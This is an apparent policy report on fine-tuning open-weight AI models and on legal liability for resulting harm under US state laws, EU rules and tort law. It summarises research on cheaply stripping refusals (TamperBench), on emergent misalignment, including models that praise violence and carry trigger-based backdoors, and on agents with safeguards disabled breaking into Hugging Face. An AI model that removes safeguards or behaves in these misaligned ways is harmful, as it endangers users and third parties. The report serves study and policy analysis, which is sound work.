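The gain in hacking was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the models tested, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

OpenAI had an interest in finding that the model was safe to release, though SecureBio's results support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They did not fine-tune rival open-weight models in the same way, so their comparison probably understates how dangerous those models could become.

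The hacking experiment tested a model that could not finish an easy simulated attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's newer agents, with some of their safeguards switched off, broke into Hugging Face. The experiment is therefore little guide to what fine-tuning would add to a model that can attack a real company.

Few developers have published a comparable test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a research review, identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

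### Safeguards are easy to remove

The broadest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers much smaller models. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights) against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

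The researchers looked for the most harmful version of each model that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some altered models complied with harmful requests but were too incompetent to help much. One model's score on the general test fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.88 and 0.93, so greater size offered no obvious protection. OpenAI also managed to remove refusals from its 120-billion-parameter model, which supports this conclusion.

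Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist tampering. The most resistant cut the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering it answered only about 18 per cent of the general test correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model.

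Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack. One reduced a model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but failed against the full-strength attack. A defence might therefore stop a careless attacker or limit accidental damage.

Developers of these defences often report that a model can withstand thousands of steps of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Even thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, since according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, such an attack might take a few minutes and cost tens of dollars.

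Modifiers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The ordinary version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. They selected the most harmful of 40 attempts at each kind of tampering, including the harmless kinds, so a company that fine-tunes a model once in good faith should usually see less damage. It could check by repeating the original safety tests.

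### Narrow training can have broad effects

Those safety tests could miss harmful behaviour that appears outside the task a model was fine-tuned on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then praised Nazi ideology, recommended violence and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developer intended. The original model gave no such answers.

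The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It seems to depend on the intent implied by the training examples, because the same flawed code had no similar effect when the user in the examples requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned. A modifier that checked only for refusals could approve a model that gave dangerous advice in response to harmless requests. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, which would be even harder to detect.

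The 20 per cent figure depends on the questions asked. On a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the effect is broad but varies considerably between questions. But more capable models may be more susceptible. Betley and colleagues report a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost no effect in weaker models.

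Other researchers have produced the effect with different models and subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty afterwards reduced the rate only to between 21 and 24 per cent.

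Prevention has worked better in at least one experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that seemed to produce the bad behaviour. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers, which is good evidence that the pattern was a cause of the misalignment. Researchers still disagree about why training on a narrow task changes behaviour so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that different fine-tuned models can go wrong in different ways, so a single misalignment rate can hide what has changed in each one.

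Most of these experiments used training material that researchers had deliberately made harmful. A company adapting a model for customer service is unlikely to do that, though it might use poor data without noticing. Betley and colleagues cite one study in which ordinary incorrect material written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the models tended to become incoherent too, which would make the fault easier to notice.

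### Post-training can now outweigh the first run

When California's legislators were debating SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold in June 2024, post-training used very little computing power. Howard (2024) wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the first training run generally took more than 99 per cent of the total computing power used to train a model.

That is no longer a safe assumption. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computing to spend on reinforcement learning rose with model size, from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million. The leading models are hundreds of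 times larger, so the trend is a better guide to them than the exact percentages.

Some developers already go well beyond that share. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. A rough calculation shows how this compares with the open-weight model's first run:

- Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and the first run covered 23.8 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
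- Nvidia's similar B200 chip can theoretically perform 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. If Reflection AI's chips averaged only a tenth of that speed, the reinforcement learning took about 5.7 × 10^24 operations, or 1.7 times as many as the first run.

The true ratio depends on how busy the chips were, but post-training was clearly a large part of the project.

### Two products that began as someone else's model

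Companies can also do post-training on this scale on models that other companies originally trained. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this in March 2026 after users found references to Kimi. A Cursor vice-president said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot.

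Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on a large dataset, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" and said Cursor used the model through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). It started from the same Kimi model, but Cursor's share of the computing had risen to 85 per cent, according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 61.7 to 69.3 per cent.

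Thomson Reuters spent much less to adapt Qwen3.5-397B, another Chinese open-weight model, for legal, tax and journalistic work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Thomson* that the final training run used 4.6 × 10^23 operations and cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

The resulting model, Thomson, averaged 78.5 per cent across the company's chosen tests, up from 73.0 per cent. That put it ahead of GPT-5.4 and one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. The tests gave a lot of weight to Thomson's specialities, and its coding score fell. Even so, a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists added a good deal of skill to a strong open model. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning in general can add only a little skill. Another team might get further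 in a dangerous field if it had good enough data and a reliable way to score the model's work.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

The table compares several changes with SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is only a point of comparison, since the bill might not have covered the models these companies started from.

| Change to a model | Computing or cost | Share of 3 × 10^25 operations | Measured result |
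|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an open model's safeguards | Possibly tens of dollars | Negligible | Much greater compliance with harmful requests |
| Changing Qwen's values before the main Thomson training | 5.1 × 10^20 operations | 0.002% | Political neutrality score up from 51.5 to 85.3; adversarial safety score down from 95.9 to 78.8 |
| Training Thomson | 4.6 × 10^23 operations; less than $450,000 | 1.5% | Average legal score up from 73.3 to 78.4; adversarial safety score of 93.4 |
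| Training Composer 2.5 | 85% of the model's total computing | Unknown, possibly over 100% | Better programming |

The run that changed Qwen's values took 210 chip-hours, which would have cost about $1,100 at the price implied by Thomson's final run. It made the model more politically neutral, as intended, but less safe in adversarial tests (attempts to provoke harmful answers). The run that followed used about 900 times as much computing and restored most of the lost safety.

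Howard gave an earlier example, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen 2. The original model answered that Taiwan "has never been a country", while the fine-tuned version described it as a sovereign state whose status was disputed. The fine-tuning took about 0.03 per cent as long as the original training. Howard saw the new answers as an improvement but expected the Chinese Communist Party to disagree, and counting the operations used in fine-tuning can't settle whether such a change is for the better.

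A dangerous change could cost far more than these and still fall below a threshold like SB 1047's. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case experiment had a seven-figure budget, less than the $10 million a modifier had to spend under the bill to take on a developer's duties.

The threshold could apply to a company making an ordinary product. Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2.5 would exceed 3 × 10^25 operations if Kimi K2.5 took more than about 5.3 × 10^24 to train. For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts training at 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Composer's purpose is benign, but programming ability can also help with hacking, so Cursor's additional training isn't certain to be harmless.

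The amount of computing used is a better guide to added skill, because large improvements usually take a lot of training. A company can also estimate that amount before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous behaviour only once there is a model to test.

But even the count of operations is uncertain. Chen and colleagues got 4.6 × 10^23 for Thomson by estimating how efficiently the chips ran at each stage. Assuming 30 per cent efficiency throughout would have given less than half that, and assuming full efficiency would have given 7.1 × 10^23. They included the computing for AI models that graded Thomson's answers during training, which another company might leave out. Epoch AI, a research group, raises a similar problem when a larger model writes the training material, because it is unclear whether the total should include the computing that produced the larger model.

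### From test results to real harm

None of these experiments measured a critical harm. A harmfulness score of 0.9 means a model gave compliant, specific and convincing answers, which could still be wrong. A person trying to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack, and success at one step doesn't mean someone could complete the rest.

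The danger that a modifier adds also depends on what was already available. If another open model will answer the same question, removing one model's refusals changes little. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that releasing gpt-oss added only a small risk. They also warned that a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually produce a very dangerous open model.

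Refusals matter more as models become more capable. If a developer published the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, someone could remove its refusals and, without teaching it anything new, do far more damage than OpenAI's researchers could by removing those of gpt-oss.

The intrusion at Hugging Face caused real damage, but no outside modifier was involved. It is evidence of what capable models can do with fewer restrictions, but little evidence of how often a modifier's changes would lead to the same result.

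## Who answers today for harm done by a fine-tuned model?

Someone injured by a fine-tuned model can sue the company that modified it, the original developer, or both, under ordinary negligence and product liability law. Courts have rarely applied either to AI models, so the outcome is hard to predict. The American frontier laws add only duties to publish and report, and it isn't clear whether these apply to companies that modify someone else's model. In the European Union, by contrast, companies that make very large modifications take on regulatory duties, and a new product liability law treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

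One example shows how differently these rules work. A startup downloads an open-weight model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It spends another 2 × 10^25 operations making the model better at finding security holes in software, and sells access to the result.

### Do the state laws count the original model's computing?

How the state laws treat the startup depends on what counts towards their threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes the computing used to train the model in the first place, plus whatever goes into later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or similarly significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate text uses the same words.

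If the laws are read to count the computing used to train the original model as well as the startup's own, the startup's total is 5.2 × 10^26 operations, and it has trained a frontier model. If only its own computing counts, its total is a fifth of the threshold, and the laws place no duties on it.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that the statute seems to require a cumulative count of training compute, which could produce odd results. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and fine-tuning one for customer service might technically make it a frontier developer. Airbnb might be unable to find out, because Alibaba didn't disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen. Gluck also describes the count as cumulative but doesn't address what happens when two companies do the training.

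*More on SB 53*, a commentary written before the bill passed, takes the opposite view. It relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. On this reading, the startup has used only 2 × 10^25 operations, because somebody else used the rest. A reader replied in the comments that the clause on fine-tuning seems to count the original training run no matter who does the fine-tuning.

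The commentary has the better argument. The clause on fine-tuning helps determine whether a *model* is a frontier model, but the duties fall on a frontier *developer*, and that definition depends on one person's computing. The cumulative reading would also make anyone who made a material change to a large enough open model a frontier developer, even if the change cost only a few hundred dollars. That fits badly with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. However, the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and a court could decide that these include the cumulative count.

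The answer matters little for the startup, though it would matter more for a large company. With revenue of $500 million or less, the startup would have to provide the basic report and incident notices, but it wouldn't face the civil penalties. It would also have to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, follow whistleblower protections.

Under the narrower reading, Curl notes, companies such as Cursor could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight, because they start from someone else's weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller existing model among four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a computing threshold. Curl proposes counting all the computing but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, a test that would include Google and exclude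 Airbnb.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The enacted law only lets it make recommendations to the legislature, although Curl writes that it can update the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour counting only the modifier's own computing, because the modifier at least knows that amount. New York's regulators can make rules, so they may be able to settle the question sooner.

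It is also unclear when the original developer must publish a new report. The duty applies when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of its model, and *More on SB 53* shared the trade groups' complaint that the bill didn't specify whose modifications counted. The enacted text ties the duty to deployment, so a developer that published its weights and had nothing to do with the startup's version probably owes no new report. It might have to publish one if it hosted the startup's version and offered it to other customers.

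### The EU's one-third test

The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentioned companies that modify general-purpose models and limited their duties to the modification, but the Act lacked a test for when those duties begin. Some older articles were wrong to say that the Act ignores fine-tuning, including the Communications of the ACM column on SB 1047's veto, which stated that the Act "does not address fine-tuning".

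Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

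The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing. Under a fixed threshold, the same modification could meet the test in a large model but not in a small one. The Commission expected few companies to meet the test in 2025 but thought the number would grow. Cursor would now meet it easily, since by its own figures it used more than five times as much computing on Composer 2.5 as went into the original model. The duties would apply to Cursor if Composer counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU.

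A modifier may not know how much computing the original took. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- If the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that number, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

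The startup's modification is 4 per cent of the original, far below a third, but six times the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. If the startup could not estimate the original figure, the same training would make it a provider.

The startup should usually be able to avoid this. It needs only good evidence that training the original model took at least 6 × 10^25 operations, three times its own total. The guidelines include methods for estimating computing. For an open-weight model, the startup could multiply the number of parameters, which is public, by a reasonable estimate of the amount of training data, and then by the usual factor of six. The original provider has to record its computing in the documentation it keeps for regulators, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't expressly list that figure among the information the provider must give to companies building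 on the model.

A modifier that becomes a provider takes on duties that depend on the original model. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. A company outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission says it shifts these duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

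According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that when a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for the modified model's compliance, even though it didn't make the changes. Orrick identifies an exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Read broadly, that exception would override much of the rule, since most companies give their products their own names. The startup would therefore be unwise to rely on the 4 per cent figure alone.

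The guidelines also leave open who counts as the modifier when a company fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor, so the original provider might remain responsible for changes its customers request. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

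If the startup builds a high-risk system around the model and sells it, such as one for managing critical infrastructure, the Act's rules for those systems apply whether or not the startup is also a provider of the model. But the EU has postponed most of these rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

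| Rule | Comparison | Result for the startup |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws, cumulative reading | 5.2 × 10^26 against 10^26 | Frontier developer; basic report and incident notices |
| State frontier laws, own computing only | 2 × 10^25 against 10^26 | No duties |
| EU guidelines, original computing known | 4% against 33% | Probably not a provider, unless its branding makes it one |
| EU guidelines, original computing unknown | 2 × 10^25 against 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
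| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 2 × 10^25 against 3 × 10^25 | Original developer stays responsible |

None of these rules compensates injured people, who have to rely on other law. *Beyond Training* cites the researcher Kontosis's view that the AI Act leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved.

### Negligence, and the problem of the criminal in the middle

Suppose one of the startup's customers uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and several patients are injured. The patients could sue the attacker, but they may never find out who it was, and an attacker rarely has enough money to compensate them. So they sue the startup and the original developer instead.

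In a negligence case, the patients must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injuries. If the startup's fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals and the startup never repeated the original safety tests, a jury might well find this careless, because those tests cost little compared with the harm a hacking tool can do.

Causation is harder to prove. The patients have to show that the carelessness made a difference, and the startup can argue that the attacker would otherwise have taken another open model, removed its refusals for tens of dollars and broken in anyway. That argument would be good if the attack needed only ordinary skill, but much weaker if it depended on abilities that the startup's training had added.

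Curl lists California's AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly covers defendants who modified the AI as well as those who developed or used it. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

The startup will also argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of responsibility for the harm. American courts sometimes accept this when the crime was unforeseeable. But under the usual rule, summarised in the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a crime doesn't protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that crime likely. A hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an unattended desk can't use a burglar's theft of them as a defence. The startup was selling a tool for finding security holes, and the main reason it needed to be careful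 was that criminals might use the tool.

The original developer is in a stronger position because two other parties made independent decisions after it published the weights. It could certainly have foreseen that people would fine-tune the model, since that is one purpose of publishing weights, and it probably knew that they could remove the safeguards. But foreseeing the danger doesn't by itself make the developer careless. The patients would need to identify something that a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing how dangerous the model became after fine-tuning, and show that this would have prevented the attack.

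The developer might answer that hardly anyone in the industry publishes such tests. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

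SB 53 may indirectly help plaintiffs. In the act's findings, the legislature states that collective safety depends partly on frontier developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding creates no new duty, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. Developers' published safety frameworks could be more useful, because they record which dangers a developer knew about and what it promised to do.

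If a jury finds both companies careless, it divides the fault between them. In California, each defendant may still have to pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. An original developer with 10 per cent of the fault could therefore have to pay all of the patients' medical bills if the startup went bankrupt.

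Many other people would probably recover nothing, because American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for financial loss without injury or property damage. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when residents moved away. A cyberattack that cost businesses a billion dollars in lost trade might qualify as a catastrophe under a frontier law and still leave most of them without a claim.

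### American product liability

Under product liability law in many states, a commercial seller is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But when the alleged defect is in the design or the warnings, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence.

It is unclear whether an AI model counts as a product under product liability law, which courts have traditionally applied to physical goods and not to services or ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son had long conversations with a chatbot and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that her product liability claims over the app's design could go ahead, as could her claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury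 decided whether the product was defective or who was responsible.

The claim against Google matters for the startup's case because a frontier model is often a component of someone else's product. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that helped the startup fine-tune the model would therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that only published the weights.

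A developer can also argue that the startup changed the product. New York's highest court accepted this defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design because its customer had substantially altered a safe machine. Removing a model's refusals seems rather similar to cutting a hole in the safety gate.

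The same court limited the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A teenager had lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about the danger of a modification it could foresee, even if the modification rules out a claim about the design. But a warning would do little to stop a startup that had removed the safeguards deliberately, and it would not help patients who had never heard of the model.

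California gives the original developer less protection. A later modification is a complete defence for a manufacturer there only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and fine-tuning an open-weight model is highly foreseeable. The patients would still have to prove that the model was defective when it left the developer, and it is far from obvious that a model is defective because someone else can retrain it.

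The startup could be liable for more than its 4 per cent share of the computing suggests. A company that sells a finished product is generally liable for defects in the components it bought, and one that sells another company's product as its own can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. If these rules apply to models, the startup could have to pay for harm caused by a flaw already in the weights it downloaded. It could try to recover the money from the original developer, but open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties. Such a disclaimer can bind the startup, which accepted the licence, but it doesn't bind the patients.

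### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 EU directive still governs earlier ones. A model modified and released after that date should therefore fall under the new rules even if the original weights are older.

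The directive has no computing threshold. If product-safety law defines a substantial modification for the product in question, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

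The startup could meet both conditions with 4 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, or with much less. The Commission's one-third test doesn't protect it, because the FAQ states that the guidelines apply only to the AI Act. A company could therefore modify a model too little to have any duties under the AI Act and still be fully liable as a manufacturer. The condition about foresight might, awkwardly, leave the original developer with more of the liability if its risk assessment was thorough. If that assessment had considered this kind of fine-tuning, the startup could argue that its modification was not substantial.

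Under Article 11, a modifier that becomes a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product its modification did not affect. That works well for a car with new brakes and an old steering fault. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning can change all of the weights at once. In experiments on emergent misalignment, it has also altered behaviour unrelated to the training data. The startup would have to show that the original model already behaved in the same dangerous way, and the obvious method would be to keep an untouched copy and run the same tests on both.

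The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights for research would normally qualify for this exception. A company that gives its weights away in order to sell hosting or support might not, and courts will have to decide where commercial activity begins. The exception does not protect a business that builds exempt software into a commercial product. That business can be liable for defects in the software, so the startup might be the only defendant the patients could sue under the directive.

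Several rules make these cases easier for claimants to win. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its causal link to the injury, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party's act contributed to the damage, which weakens the argument about the attacker. A manufacturer also can't limit its liability to injured people by contract.

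The patients must still show that the model was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is fairly easy to apply to a medical device that gives the wrong dose. It is harder to apply to the startup's model, which did exactly what its user asked and hurt third parties. A court could find that the public is entitled to expect a commercial hacking tool to refuse to attack a hospital, but the directive contains no explicit rule to that effect.

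Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The hospital can't use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network and would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in those negligence claims, but abandoned it in 2025.

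Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties, so if a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the new rules against a company until the national law is in place.

### Bills that would change the answer

The AI LEAD Act would create something like the European rule in American federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in September 2025 as S. 2937. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failings. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as if it were the developer.

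This would spare the patients the argument over whether a model is a product and make the startup an obvious defendant. Under the bill, liability depends on what the modifier changed, not on how many operations the change took, so it could cover modifications that took little computing and that SB 1047 would have left with the original developer. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. Like H.R. 9917, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it this session.

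A broader House proposal would change regulatory duties but mostly not affect lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. For three years, the act would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which would probably suspend much of SB 53 and its counterparts. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, so the patients could probably still sue for negligence.

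The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce set criteria for when a modification is "substantial", which could settle questions that the state laws leave open. Only companies with revenue above $50 million would count as frontier developers, so a startup below that level would have no duties under the frontier rules, however much computing it had used or inherited.

Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would shield frontier developers that had published their safety documents from liability for critical harms caused by mere carelessness. If the attack on the hospital counted as a critical harm, the patients would lose their negligence claim against the original developer.

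The patients might then be able to sue only the startup. The shield is for developers of frontier models, so whether it also covered the startup could depend on the same dispute about whose computing counts. If computing is counted cumulatively, the startup might gain the protection by publishing the same documents, and the patients could lose both claims. SB 3444 will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

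## Should companies that fine-tune frontier models answer for critical harms?

A company that knowingly removes a frontier model's safeguards, or trains the model to be much better at something dangerous, should answer for the critical harm that results. The case for holding most other modifiers liable is weak because their changes are harmless. The original developer should stay responsible for dangers it could foresee, partly because it is often the only company involved that could pay for a catastrophe. A small modifier can't lose more than it owns, so liability alone would do little to make it careful.

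### Four possible rules

Suppose the startup that trained an open-weight model to find security holes is worth $20 million. One of its customers uses the model to attack dozens of hospitals and does $1 billion of damage. The original developer is worth far more than that. The law could divide responsibility between the two companies in four ways. ("Tort law" means the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability.)

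| Rule | What victims could collect | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer answers for everything | Probably the full $1 billion | The startup has little reason to be careful |
| Modifier answers for its changes | At most $20 million | The original developer has little reason to make its safeguards hard to remove |
| Both answer | Up to $1 billion, if victims can claim the whole sum from either company | Both have a reason to be careful |
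| Ordinary tort law alone decides | Anything from nothing to $1 billion | Depends on what each company expects a court to do |

Early versions of SB 1047, which placed no duties on the makers of derivatives, came close to the first rule. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a dangerous ability could count against the original model even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model", so developers could rarely rule out such abilities. This objection is too strong for cheap changes, since a developer can strip its own model's safeguards and test the result. It is fair for large changes, because nobody can test in advance what another company's private data and $15 million of computing will add.

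Holding only the original developer liable could also hurt the companies that modify its models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents of SB 1047 feared companies like Meta would close off their models to reduce their liability. Startups that couldn't afford to train a model from scratch would then have nothing to build on. Senator Wiener added the fine-tuning threshold partly to address this concern.

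The law can hold both companies responsible without splitting every loss equally between them. If it did split losses equally, regardless of fault, a $3 million precaution that prevented $5 million of expected harm would save the company that took it only $2.5 million, so neither company would take it. Negligence law avoids this problem by basing each company's liability on whether it took reasonable care. A company that took reasonable care pays nothing, so a careless company can't count on the other to pay half.

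### Who could have prevented the harm?

The modifier is the last company to change the model, and it knows what the change is for. The startup chose to train its model on security holes, and it decides who may buy access. The original developer may never have heard of the startup. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a study of policy options for the EU and the UK, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) doubt that original developers can predict or reduce the risks of every modification. They add that a modifier may find the danger easier to foresee when its change concerns one field.

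But a modifier can know exactly what its product is for and still not understand the model. Williams and colleagues point out that it may know little about how the original developer trained the model and weaken the safeguards without noticing. If it fine-tunes through a hosted service, it may be unable to add protections of its own. A company of ten programmers is also unlikely to employ a specialist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

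Requiring every modifier to assess every catastrophic risk would therefore produce many poor assessments. Williams and colleagues have this worry about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If many more companies had to write them, there might be too few experts to do the work and too few officials to check it.

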